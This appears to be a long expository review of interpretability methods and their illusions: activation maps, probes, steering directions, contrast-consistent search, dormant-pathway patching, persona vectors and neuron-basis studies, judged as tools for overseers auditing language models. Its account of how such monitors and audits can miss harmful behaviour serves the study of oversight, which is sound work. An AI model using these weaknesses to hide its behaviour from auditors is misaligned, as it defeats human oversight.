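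A map of activations can mislead an overseer in the same way the genome map misled its readers. If a language model's activations change gradually as requests become more harmful, a UMAP map coloured by "harmful" and "harmless" could still show two separate clusters, and the overseer might conclude that the model makes a sharp distinction. The borderline requests, where a sharp distinction would matter most, might be split between the clusters, with nothing on the map to show that their activations were close together.

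### A map of language-model embeddings

Bergam and colleagues also tested t-SNE on the output of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They used the model to turn each of 2,225 BBC news articles into a list of 1,024 numbers. The articles belong to five topics: business, entertainment, politics, sport and technology.

The team then added 220 artificial points, each halfway between the centre of a large group of articles and the average of ten random articles. This halved the map's silhouette score for the real articles, although the articles themselves had not changed. In a separate test, the team added 1,100 outliers to the original articles. Each outlier's distance from the articles was 80 to 100 per cent of the width of the whole set of articles. The topics stayed as distinct as before, and little on the map showed that a third of its points were far from any article.

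Bergam and colleagues conclude that a reader cannot tell from the distances on a t-SNE map how strong the clusters are or how extreme an outlier is. In some cases, the reader cannot even tell whether clusters or outliers exist.

Suppose a company maps a million conversations between its model and the public to show an auditor how people use the model. The map may well be a good guide to the common topics. But if the model helped with something dangerous in a hundred of those conversations, the map could place them at the edge of a large cluster of chemistry homework, even if they were very different from all the others. To find them, the auditor would need to search for unusual conversations in the original high-dimensional space, where their distance from the rest can still be measured.

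## Single directions in a model's activations

To search a million conversations in the full activation space, an auditor needs something a program can compute for each one, usually a single number. If h is the list of activations for one input and v is a direction in activation space, the program computes the dot product v·h. The auditor reads this number as a score for "harmful", "true" or whatever label v carries. In a layer with 4,096 activations, the score ignores the 4,095 dimensions orthogonal to v.

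The need for such scores, and for other tools that inspect activations directly, is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team worries more than before about oversight that relies on a model's outputs and written reasoning, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

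### Neurons, probes and steering directions

The simplest direction v picks out a single neuron. It has a 1 in that neuron's place and zeros everywhere else, so the score is that neuron's activation. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property from a model's activations, and its weights are the direction v. Steering a model means adding a multiple of v to its activations while it runs, to change its behaviour.

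The best direction for reading a property can be a poor one for changing it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compares two ways to compute a direction from statements labelled true or false. One is logistic regression, which settles on the flat boundary with the widest gap between the two groups, if a flat boundary can separate them. The other subtracts the mean activation of the false statements from that of the true ones.

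Suppose a true statement adds (1, 0) to the activations, a false one subtracts it, and sentence length adds some multiple of (1, 1). If true and false statements are equally long on average, the difference in means points along (1, 0). If the lengths vary enough, logistic regression instead finds (1, −1), because sentence length cancels out along that direction. Projecting onto (1, −1) separates true statements from false ones perfectly, but steering along it also changes the representation of sentence length, because (1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1).

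Any two groups of activations have a difference in means, even if both come from the same distribution. If you draw 200 points of independent noise in 4,096 dimensions, label half of them "true" at random, and project all 200 onto the difference between the group means, the two groups land about 9 standard deviations apart and a histogram shows two separate humps. With m points per group in d dimensions, the gap is about √(2d/m) standard deviations. It arises because each point contributes to the mean of its own group, and it disappears for new points from the same distribution.

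### One neuron, several meanings

Researchers usually label a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) for the last layer of BERT, which turns each sentence into 768 numbers. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most strongly to those that began with a date and described a historical event. In a collection of novels, the sentences that activated it most were about characters pulling things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat.

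To find out how common this was, the team used four collections totaling 624,712 sentences. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-scoring or random.

| Ten sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest scores for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

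Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern in the sentences that activate a direction most is not evidence that the model uses that direction. The patterns also changed with the collection of sentences, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how sentences are arranged in activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, and sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences farthest out in a given direction are therefore often neighbours, and each collection has different ones. Annotators also imposed some patterns of their own. One saw a pattern in 27 of 30 sets, and another did in 23 of 40.

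Some directions kept their meaning. The team sorted sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 words occurred in each group. For 1.6 per cent of the pairs of a neuron and a word, the word became steadily more frequent as activation rose in all four collections, or steadily less frequent in all four. If the groups were in random order, this would happen to about one pair in 100 million. But the words that showed this pattern with the most neurons were very common ones, such as "can", "is" and "are", which would be hard to guess from a neuron's ten top sentences.

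The top inputs can also be a poor sample of what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng report in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs that activate it more weakly are often very different from the top ones.

### Plots of true and false statements

Plots by Marks and Tegmark are among the best evidence that a single direction can carry a meaningful label. Marks and Tegmark wrote simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and gave them to three LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They chose which activations to plot by patching, which means replacing some activations in one run of a model with those from another run. Replacing the activations at the end of a false statement with those from a true one made the model more likely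 to answer "TRUE".

In the two larger models, the first two principal components of these activations separated true statements from false ones. PCA does not use the labels, so the separation cannot be an artefact of fitting them, as it was in the noise example. The separation does depend on the choice of statements, however. Marks and Tegmark kept everything except truth as constant as they could, which left few other features to dominate the first components.

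A direction that separates true from false both for plain statements about cities and for their negations cannot just be tracking how probable the text is. For the plain statements, the correlation between truth and the probability that the 70-billion-weight model gives the text is 0.85. For the negations it is −0.63, because the model gives a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in".

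In the plots, true and false statements did not always separate along the same direction. In a middle layer of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the one for their negations. The two directions were opposite in earlier layers and lined up in later ones. For statements with "larger than" and those with "smaller than", true separated from false in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model and in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter one.

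Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations represent both truth and a second feature, such as how strongly the two words in a statement are associated. Suppose each feature is either 1 or −1, and a probe trained on plain statements measures their sum. A true plain statement scores 2 and a false one −2. In a negated statement the features have opposite signs, so true and false ones both score 0 and the probe doesn't separate them. Training on both plain and negated statements should correct this.

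The other two lines of evidence are stronger than the plots. Probes trained on one set of statements also worked on sets with different topics and sentence structures. When Marks and Tegmark changed the activations along the directions they found, the model treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Directions computed as differences in means influenced the model's answers more than directions from other methods did, although all of them classified statements about equally well.

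*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a plausible reason why such a direction would exist. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. Recognising whether the surrounding text is true or false helps such a model predict what comes next. The toy model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false along a direction. Experiments with pretrained language models supported this pattern.

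### A search for knowledge

Everyone knows the answers to Marks and Tegmark's statements. An overseer also wants to know what a model knows when people do not have the answer and cannot provide labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced, tries to find a truth direction without labels. A program asks a question twice, once with "yes" and once with "no" as the answer, and records the activations x⁺ and x⁻. It subtracts the average of all the "yes" activations from each x⁺ and of all the "no" activations from each x⁻, rescales both, and trains a probe p to minimise the sum over all questions of

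[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term requires the probabilities of the two answers to add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from giving each answer a probability of one half.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy both requirements perfectly. For example, let p(x⁺) be 1 and p(x⁻) be 0 if the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse if it has an odd number. Both terms are then zero for every question. The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that it can be linear or that training will find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

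They asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two simpler methods, PCA and clustering, had classified the reviews well without the extra words. Once the words were added, all three methods classified the reviews no better than chance. PCA and clustering instead separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", and so did many of the 50 CCS runs, some perfectly.

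PCA here uses the difference between x⁺ and x⁻, so the effect of "Banana" would cancel if the word added the same numbers to both. It doesn't cancel, so the model must combine the word with the answer in some way, even though this doesn't help with the task.

In a more realistic version, the researchers told the model "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. For a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to state Alice's opinion more emphatically to get a similarly clear result. In another test, the prompt described Alice's general views but didn't give her opinion on each text. On the texts where those views mattered, almost half of the CCS runs learned Alice's opinion.

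Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. CCS made much the same predictions as PCA, which doesn't require consistency. In an audit, the user could play Alice's role, as could the kind of person whose writing the model is imitating. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods without labels to have the same difficulty, though this is a conjecture.

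### Switching on an unused pathway

Changing a model's activations along a direction can change its behaviour in the expected way even if the model does not ordinarily use that direction, so intervention is not a complete remedy. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a very small network.

The network copies its input x to its output through three hidden neurons with activations (x, 0, x). The output is

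0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The third neuron carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is always zero.

We now patch along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected neuron with the dormant one. The current input is 1, and we take the new score from a run with input 5.

1. The activations are (1, 0, 1) in the current run and (5, 0, 5) in the other.
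2. Their scores along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, a difference of 4/√2.
3. Adding this difference times v adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

The patch produces the same output as it would if v carried the signal, but v excludes the only neuron that carries it. The disconnected neuron's activation differs between the inputs, and the patch uses that difference to activate the dormant neuron.

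Each layer of a transformer contains a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), whose hidden neurons add their results to the residual stream, the running sum of all the layers' outputs. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on the rest of the model.

Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The right answer is Mary, and earlier work had found that the model uses the order of the two names to choose it. They searched for directions that made the model behave as if the order were reversed, and tested them on sentences with new names and wording. They measured the model's preference as the difference between its scores for the two names. A drop of more than 100 per cent means the model scores the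 wrong name higher on average.

| What the patch replaces | Drop in the preference for the right name | Wrong answers after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in an MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
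| The whole residual stream at that point | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP layer, one direction seems to do what the entire layer cannot, and most of the effect vanishes with the disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. (For the residual stream, the disconnected part is whatever three attention heads known to matter for this task do not read.)

The same illusion appeared when the researchers patched one fact over another, for example to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The illusion also helps explain why an earlier method for editing facts worked even in layers that did not seem to store the fact. An engineer who only wants to change the answer may not mind using a dormant pathway, but a successful edit does not show that the model stores the fact in the edited layer.

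### Illusion or discovery

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Some of them had developed the search method that Makelov's team used. They consider 4.2 per cent wrong answers a failure to find anything, and point out that a large relative drop can leave behaviour unchanged. On average, the original preference corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and cutting that preference by 46.7 per cent still leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a task and that three with this effect would together change the answer.

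Wu and colleagues also apply the check for disconnected parts to the small network's third neuron, (0, 0, 1), which obviously carries the signal. This direction also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject even the genuine direction.

This calculation has a flaw, because the formula for patching requires a direction of length 1 and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Rescaling it makes the output 5 and removes the loss of effect, although Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss even larger. The check still doesn't work in this network. Without its disconnected part, Makelov's illusory direction points the same way as (0, 0.4, 0.2), so it also gives 5 and passes. A network with one output has only one connected direction, so the check cannot tell the two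 cases apart.

The deeper disagreement concerns the choice of axes. If we replace the first two neurons' axes with (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2, the same network computes

x − x + x.

The patch changes the first term to 5 and leaves the others at 1, which gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. In this description, two real contributions normally cancel, and nothing is dormant. Wu and colleagues regard such findings as facts about how networks represent information. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the small network can be described this way, but think the description is unlikely to fit GPT-2. They found an even stronger direction of this kind after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the existence of such a direction is weak evidence of what the layer has learned. It would also be surprising if every MLP between two communicating parts of a model contained contributions that cancel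 almost exactly.

The two teams mostly agree on the findings about GPT-2. Wu's team also found a direction in the residual stream that worked about 70 per cent of the time and one in the MLP that worked about 4 per cent of the time, and also concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. They disagree more about the experiment with facts, in which Makelov's team fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction fitted to one pair may only produce that one answer.

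### Features that need two dimensions

Some features do not fit on a line at all. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes an automated search that found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. If Monday is at angle 0 and each day adds a seventh of a turn, the score along Monday's direction is the cosine of the angle:

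| Day | Score |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

Someone looking at this score would conclude that the model confuses Tuesday with Sunday. Steering with one fixed vector also fails, because adding two days requires rotating the activations. The vector that takes Monday to Wednesday moves Thursday to a point two and a half times as far from the centre as any day, and the nearest day to that point is still Thursday instead of Saturday.

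PCA readily produces curves from noise, so a ring in a plot does not by itself show that a model uses one. The paper also reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to calculate with days and months, and that the circles reflect a continuous notion of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the ring interpretation. Activations from ordinary text can fall between two weekdays, which might mean that they move around the ring, or that the surrounding words shift the activations for all seven days together. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers took passages ending in a weekday and replaced the last word with each of the seven days in turn. If all seven shift with the passage, a point between Monday and Tuesday need not represent a time between them.

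Anthropic researchers argued on the Transformer Circuits Thread that features with several dimensions would require little change to most interpretability work, and that it matters much more whether features combine linearly. That may be right for researchers, who can add a second axis, but an overseer who receives only a single score cannot.

### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

Recent work applies single directions to a model's character. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which a program can extract from a plain-language description of a trait by subtracting the model's mean activations without the trait from its mean activations with it. Developers can monitor the trait as a score, or subtract a multiple of the vector to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced. The textbook also covers work that extracted ten such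 vectors, one for each end of psychology's five main personality dimensions, and combined them by simple arithmetic.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026), from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, links a model's usual helpful persona to a single direction. Deliberate prompts can push a model away from the assistant end of this direction, and some ordinary conversations also make it drift away. A score that warned of such drift would help an overseer.

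Finding a vector is weak evidence for a trait, because the method returns a vector for any description, and even for random labels. Successful steering is better evidence, especially since persona vectors lie in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the dormant-pathway illusion less likely. A score that drifts over a long conversation is harder to interpret, because the topic and tone change too. To find out whether the drift matters, a researcher could move the activations back along the axis and see whether the usual behaviour returns.

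How much variance such an axis explains depends on which characters are compared. Pirates, ghosts and office assistants will differ mostly in how much each resembles an assistant. Among assistants that differ only in honesty, the same axis might explain almost none of the variance, although the overseer needs to know which ones are honest.

### The return to single neurons

Researchers largely gave up on interpreting single neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts to represent uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to split activations into features that are easier to interpret.

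In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) summarises the essay as claiming that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features.

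*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron can seem to have two unrelated functions. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

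These results do not refute Bolukbasi's. The "neurons" in the BERT study were the 768 numbers in the layer's output, whereas the newer studies examine the hidden neurons inside MLPs. The 2021 illusion also came from relying only on the inputs that activate a neuron most, which the newer studies avoid.

Even if individual neurons are readable, a model uses many of them at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, kept only the most active neurons in one model and set the rest to zero. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, not counting a group that is always on, raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. The post by inneratom-ai repeated this test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9 per cent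 in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An overseer who watches one neuron therefore sees very little of the computation, even if the neuron's label is correct. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

Another open question is which prompts the labels hold for. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate problems in situations they have not seen. A neuron may serve one function in ordinary text and a different one in the rare conversations that worry an auditor.

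In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical safety tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

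### Testing a direction

Suppose a developer gives an auditor a direction for "harmful intent" and a histogram in which harmful and harmless conversations hardly overlap. The auditor should first ask for the scores of conversations that weren't used to find the direction. If these come from the same source as the original conversations, they can reveal whether the gap is due to overfitting, which can produce one even in pure noise, but not whether the direction measures chemical vocabulary or rude language instead of harmful intent. Testing for that requires conversations in which those features don't coincide with harmful intent, such as harmless questions about poisons and polite requests for help with a crime.

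The auditor can then change the activations along the direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream and checking how the model uses them, as well as how they affect its answers. In an MLP layer, the auditor should also patch the whole layer and repeat the test without the direction's disconnected part. If patching the direction works better than patching the whole layer, the auditor should be suspicious of the direction.

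Both tests need a comparison with random directions. A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so the random pushes must be the same size as the one being tested. By chance alone, the developer's direction would have more effect than all of 99 random ones about once in a hundred times. This comparison is too easy to pass for a direction found by a search, because the search had many directions to choose from. It is fairer to shuffle the labels, repeat the entire search, and test what it finds on new data.

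Shuffling labels would not expose a mistake like the one in the film reviews, because the search used no labels and "Banana" and "Shed" were real features of the prompts. The researchers noticed the mistake because they knew which reviews were positive. An auditor who wants to know what a model believes about an unsolved question has no known answer to check against, and can test the direction only on questions that people can already answer.

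## How people choose and read these plots

An auditor usually sees a plot made by someone else, who chose a method, tried some settings and decided which picture to show. Most research on how people make and read such plots concerns scatterplots from PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. The participants in this research are data analysts, students and volunteers, not people who judge the safety of AI models.

### Methods that do not fit the task

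*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed papers from visual analytics, a field that develops interactive pictures for exploring data. Of the 312 papers it found from 2008 onwards, the year t-SNE appeared, 136 used an existing method to plot high-dimensional data. Of these, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP.

Two coders recorded what each paper's authors wanted to learn from their plots and sorted these aims into seven tasks. They then decided which methods suit each task based on earlier user studies, benchmarks and case studies, including some of Jeon's own. The table includes multidimensional scaling (MDS), which arranges points so that distances on the plot match the original distances as closely as possible.

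| Task | What the analyst wants to know | Methods counted as suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood identification | Which points resemble this one? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Outlier identification | Which points belong to no cluster? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Cluster identification | What groups are there? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Point distance | How different are these points? | PCA, MDS |
| Class separability | How distinct are the labelled classes? | PCA, MDS |
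| Cluster distance | How different are these clusters? | PCA, MDS |
| Cluster density | How varied are the points in this cluster? | PCA, MDS |

Jeon and colleagues counted it as misuse when a paper applied a method to an unsuitable task. Most papers chose suitable methods for the first three tasks, but misuse was much more common in the other four. t-SNE accounted for the most cases, and UMAP had the highest rate of misuse. About half the uses of PCA and MDS also counted as misuse. The pattern was similar in papers published after well-known guides to t-SNE (2016) and UMAP (2019) warned against these mistakes.

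The most relevant task for an overseer is judging class separability. Researchers commonly do this to explain how a trained model tells classes apart, but t-SNE and UMAP exaggerate the gaps between classes.

In 44 per cent of the papers, the authors gave no reason for their choice of method. Those who justified using t-SNE most often said that it represents the data faithfully, and some said this even when they used it for an unsuitable task. Researchers also often cited the original UMAP paper as evidence that UMAP preserves the large-scale structure of data, though it does not always do so.

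"Misuse" here means using a method that doesn't suit the task. The coders did not check whether a paper's conclusions were wrong, and someone who reads too much into the distance between two UMAP clusters may still be right about the clusters. The coders also counted t-SNE as suitable for finding outliers, partly because participants in an earlier user study found outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP. But t-SNE can hide outliers, as it did with the frauds in Bergam's test, so an auditor who looked for rare dangerous conversations on a t-SNE map could miss them and still be counted as using the method correctly.

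The coding also required judgement. Before the two coders discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.62 on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). They could not take settings such as perplexity into account, because almost none of the papers reported them. The review is good evidence that researchers often choose a method without considering the task, but it cannot be used to estimate how many false conclusions resulted.

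### How analysts choose a map

To find out why this happens, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 people who regularly use these methods. Six worked in visual analytics, and the others in computer vision, signal processing, human-computer interaction, chemistry, language processing and bioinformatics.

Three of them used UMAP because they thought reviewers might criticise a less familiar method. Five had followed recommendations from colleagues, and one said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification". Two had asked ChatGPT, which suggested t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. Four knew of no methods besides these three, and two of the four could hardly tell them apart.

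Eight participants had adjusted the settings of t-SNE or UMAP by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or pleasing to look at, with well-separated classes or clusters. Four of them had done so without understanding what the settings did.

Choosing one map from many can mislead readers even if every map is computed correctly. Suppose an analyst tries 20 settings on data that has no separate groups, and each map has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to show some. If the maps were independent, at least one of the 20 would show false groups 64 per cent of the time. Maps of the same data are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a reader who sees only the chosen map cannot correct for the other 19.

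All of this can happen without any intent to deceive. The participants were looking for a clear picture, and a developer would also want to show one to an auditor.

Jeon and colleagues then asked eight experts on these methods why the misuse continues. Five blamed the software, because t-SNE and UMAP have excellent programs while analysts have trouble finding ones that work for other methods. Others said that the survey papers meant to teach good practice are too difficult for beginners. All eight agreed that misuse persists, but this is weak evidence of how common it is, because Jeon and colleagues recruited experts who had published papers about the problem and asked them a question that assumed it existed.

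### A preference for separate clusters

Two of the experts suspected that people are naturally drawn to well-separated clusters. Doh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in a user study, *Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections*. They found that people choosing a projection for analysis favoured attractive, eye-catching ones over faithful ones, a bias they call visual interestingness. The bias was stronger when colours marked the labels and when participants had less time to look. Both conditions are common in presentations, where a coloured map may be on screen for only a few seconds. However, the study concerns preferences, and someone who prefers a striking map might still interpret it correctly.

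Choosing between maps by score instead of by eye does not always remove this bias, because some of the scores researchers use share it. Jeon (2025), in *Dimensionality Reduction Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)*, explains that scores based on class labels are higher for maps that keep the classes apart, on the assumption that each class forms a cluster in the original data. If harmful and harmless requests overlap in a model's activations, a faithful map would show the overlap, but a map that separated them would get a better score.

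*DumbleDR* (Morariu, Bibal and colleagues, 2021) studied preferences in more detail. Its 54 participants came from university networks, all had degrees, and most said they were familiar with machine learning and visualisation. In each trial, a participant saw eight maps of the same image collection, with thumbnails in place of dots. The participant had 15 points to divide among the maps, at most four per map, and could instead mark a map as bad. The study used 11 collections, including handwritten digits, faces, flowers and buildings, and produced 3,664 ratings.

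Participants agreed fairly well on which of two maps they preferred. On average, 18.5 per cent disagreed with the majority, ranging from 11 per cent for photographs of everyday objects to 24 per cent for those of buildings in Oxford. Participants preferred UMAP with suitable settings to t-SNE, t-SNE to PCA, and PCA to random projections.

Morariu and colleagues then trained programs to predict these choices from 23 or more measurements of each map. Some measurements compared the map with the original data, while others described only features of the picture, such as how scattered the points were and how well the classes separated. One program sorted good maps from bad ones, relying mostly on measurements of the picture. It ranked a random good map above a random bad one about 78 per cent of the time. But two measures of faithfulness to the original data helped another program predict which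 of two maps people would prefer.

The participants disliked maps that looked random, but Diaconis and Freedman's theorem implies that a random-looking map can be an accurate projection of structured data. Morariu and colleagues also found that measured quality varied widely among maps that looked random to people.

A program could spot the bad maps without looking at the original data, so Morariu and colleagues ask whether a map can show meaningful clusters that do not exist in the data. Irizarry's random points show that false clusters are possible, and the genome map shows that they can look meaningful. Morariu and colleagues were confident that their participants, who could see the images, would have noticed false clusters. But small pictures reveal only whether neighbours look alike, not how far apart two clusters are in the full space. The study also included no dataset known to lack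 clusters, so it could not measure how often false clusters fool people.

In an earlier experiment that Morariu and colleagues describe, participants had less information. Experts and novices saw nine plain scatterplots of a dataset they knew little about, and picked two good ones and a bad one. Their choices varied widely, though experts agreed with one another more than novices did. This agreement does not show that the experts chose the more faithful plots.

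### Reading a distorted map

In the user study behind some of the suitability ratings, people found clusters most accurately with t-SNE and UMAP, but judged the distances between clusters more accurately with PCA. The same reader can therefore interpret a map well for one question and badly for the next, depending on whether the method suits the question.

*Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* (Heulot, Fekete and Aupetit, 2017) reports a controlled experiment on whether showing readers the distortions would help them answer questions about outliers and clusters. The experiment compared plain maps with maps that users could colour interactively. When a user selected a point, the program coloured the other points by their original distances from it, so a false neighbour appeared close to the selected point but in the colour of a distant one.

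On tasks about a point and its surroundings, readers made errors where the plain maps were distorted, but the coloured maps remained reliable. The colours made no significant difference to finding clusters, because the plain maps already gave a suitable overview. These results suggest that readers can cope with distortion if they can look up the true distances relevant to their question. A general warning under a plot might not work as well.

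*Reflections on Dimensionality Reduction for Visual Analytics* (Aupetit, 2017), by one of the experimenters, explains that people see nearby items as a group without mental effort, so they may perceive a cluster before they consider whether it is real. Once they know that a map is distorted, they may trust it blindly anyway, reject it altogether or check it against what they already know. A single accuracy score can help them choose a map that is 85 per cent accurate over one that is 75 per cent accurate, but it doesn't show whether the remaining errors are spread across the map or concentrated in the part they care about.

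Scientists often check a plot against what they already know, which can create false confidence. For *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), Cashman, Keller and colleagues analysed the citations in 21,249 publications outside computer science, mathematics and engineering, and examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business more closely. They found that scientists often use a plot first to confirm what they know about the data and then to look for new hypotheses. Scientists commonly misinterpreted the plots, particularly when they drew conclusions from a plot's appearance.

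When a plot shows a pattern the overseer expected, its other patterns can seem more reliable than they are. Suppose a t-SNE map of a model's activations puts French and English prompts in separate clusters, as the overseer expected. The overseer may then trust the map when it shows a wide gap between honest and deceptive answers. But t-SNE usually separates real clusters correctly even when the widths of the gaps between them are meaningless, so the separation of the languages doesn't show that the width of the second gap means anything.

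Cashman and colleagues also found that the choice of method varies by field, with t-SNE and UMAP popular in biology and medicine, and PCA more common in physics, chemistry and business. The figures from visual analytics therefore do not represent science as a whole. The studies are also not fully independent, since Hyeon Jeon co-wrote Cashman's study, the review of 136 papers and the study of visual interestingness.

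### A redesigned chart of the same biased model

Few studies of plots measure what readers think of the model behind the plot. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) is an exception, and describes experiments with 818 people. About three quarters of them described themselves as beginners in machine learning or had no knowledge of it.

The charts in these experiments explained individual decisions by a model and were not projections. The model recommended whether to approve a loan, and each chart showed how strongly the applicant's age, education, occupation, working hours and sex had influenced the result. The model was biased, approving loans for 24 per cent of men but only 1.4 per cent of women in test data. Each participant saw seven explanations and answered questions about what the model had done, whether it was fair and how much they trusted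 it.

In one experiment, Kaufman and colleagues showed two groups charts of the same biased model in different designs. One version was meant to make the bias less noticeable. When participants moved the mouse over a feature, it displayed extra plots of how the model's output would change with that feature. The other version had neither these plots nor axes, because simpler charts had seemed to make bias easier to see.

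The results use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| What changed | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The design, from one that highlights bias to one that obscures it | −0.07 | −0.27 | 0.20 |
| The model, from biased to fairer | −0.16 | −0.33 | 0.44 |
| The chart, from implied values to explicit ones | 0.68 | 0.22 | −0.26 |

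Changing the design raised trust almost half as much as making the model fairer did, although participants understood the two designs about equally well. But the design's effect, 0.20, was small. If the scores were normally distributed, a random person who saw the obscuring version would trust the model more than a random person who saw the other version about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the design had no effect. The team had designed one version to hide the bias and the other to reveal it, so neither was a neutral baseline.

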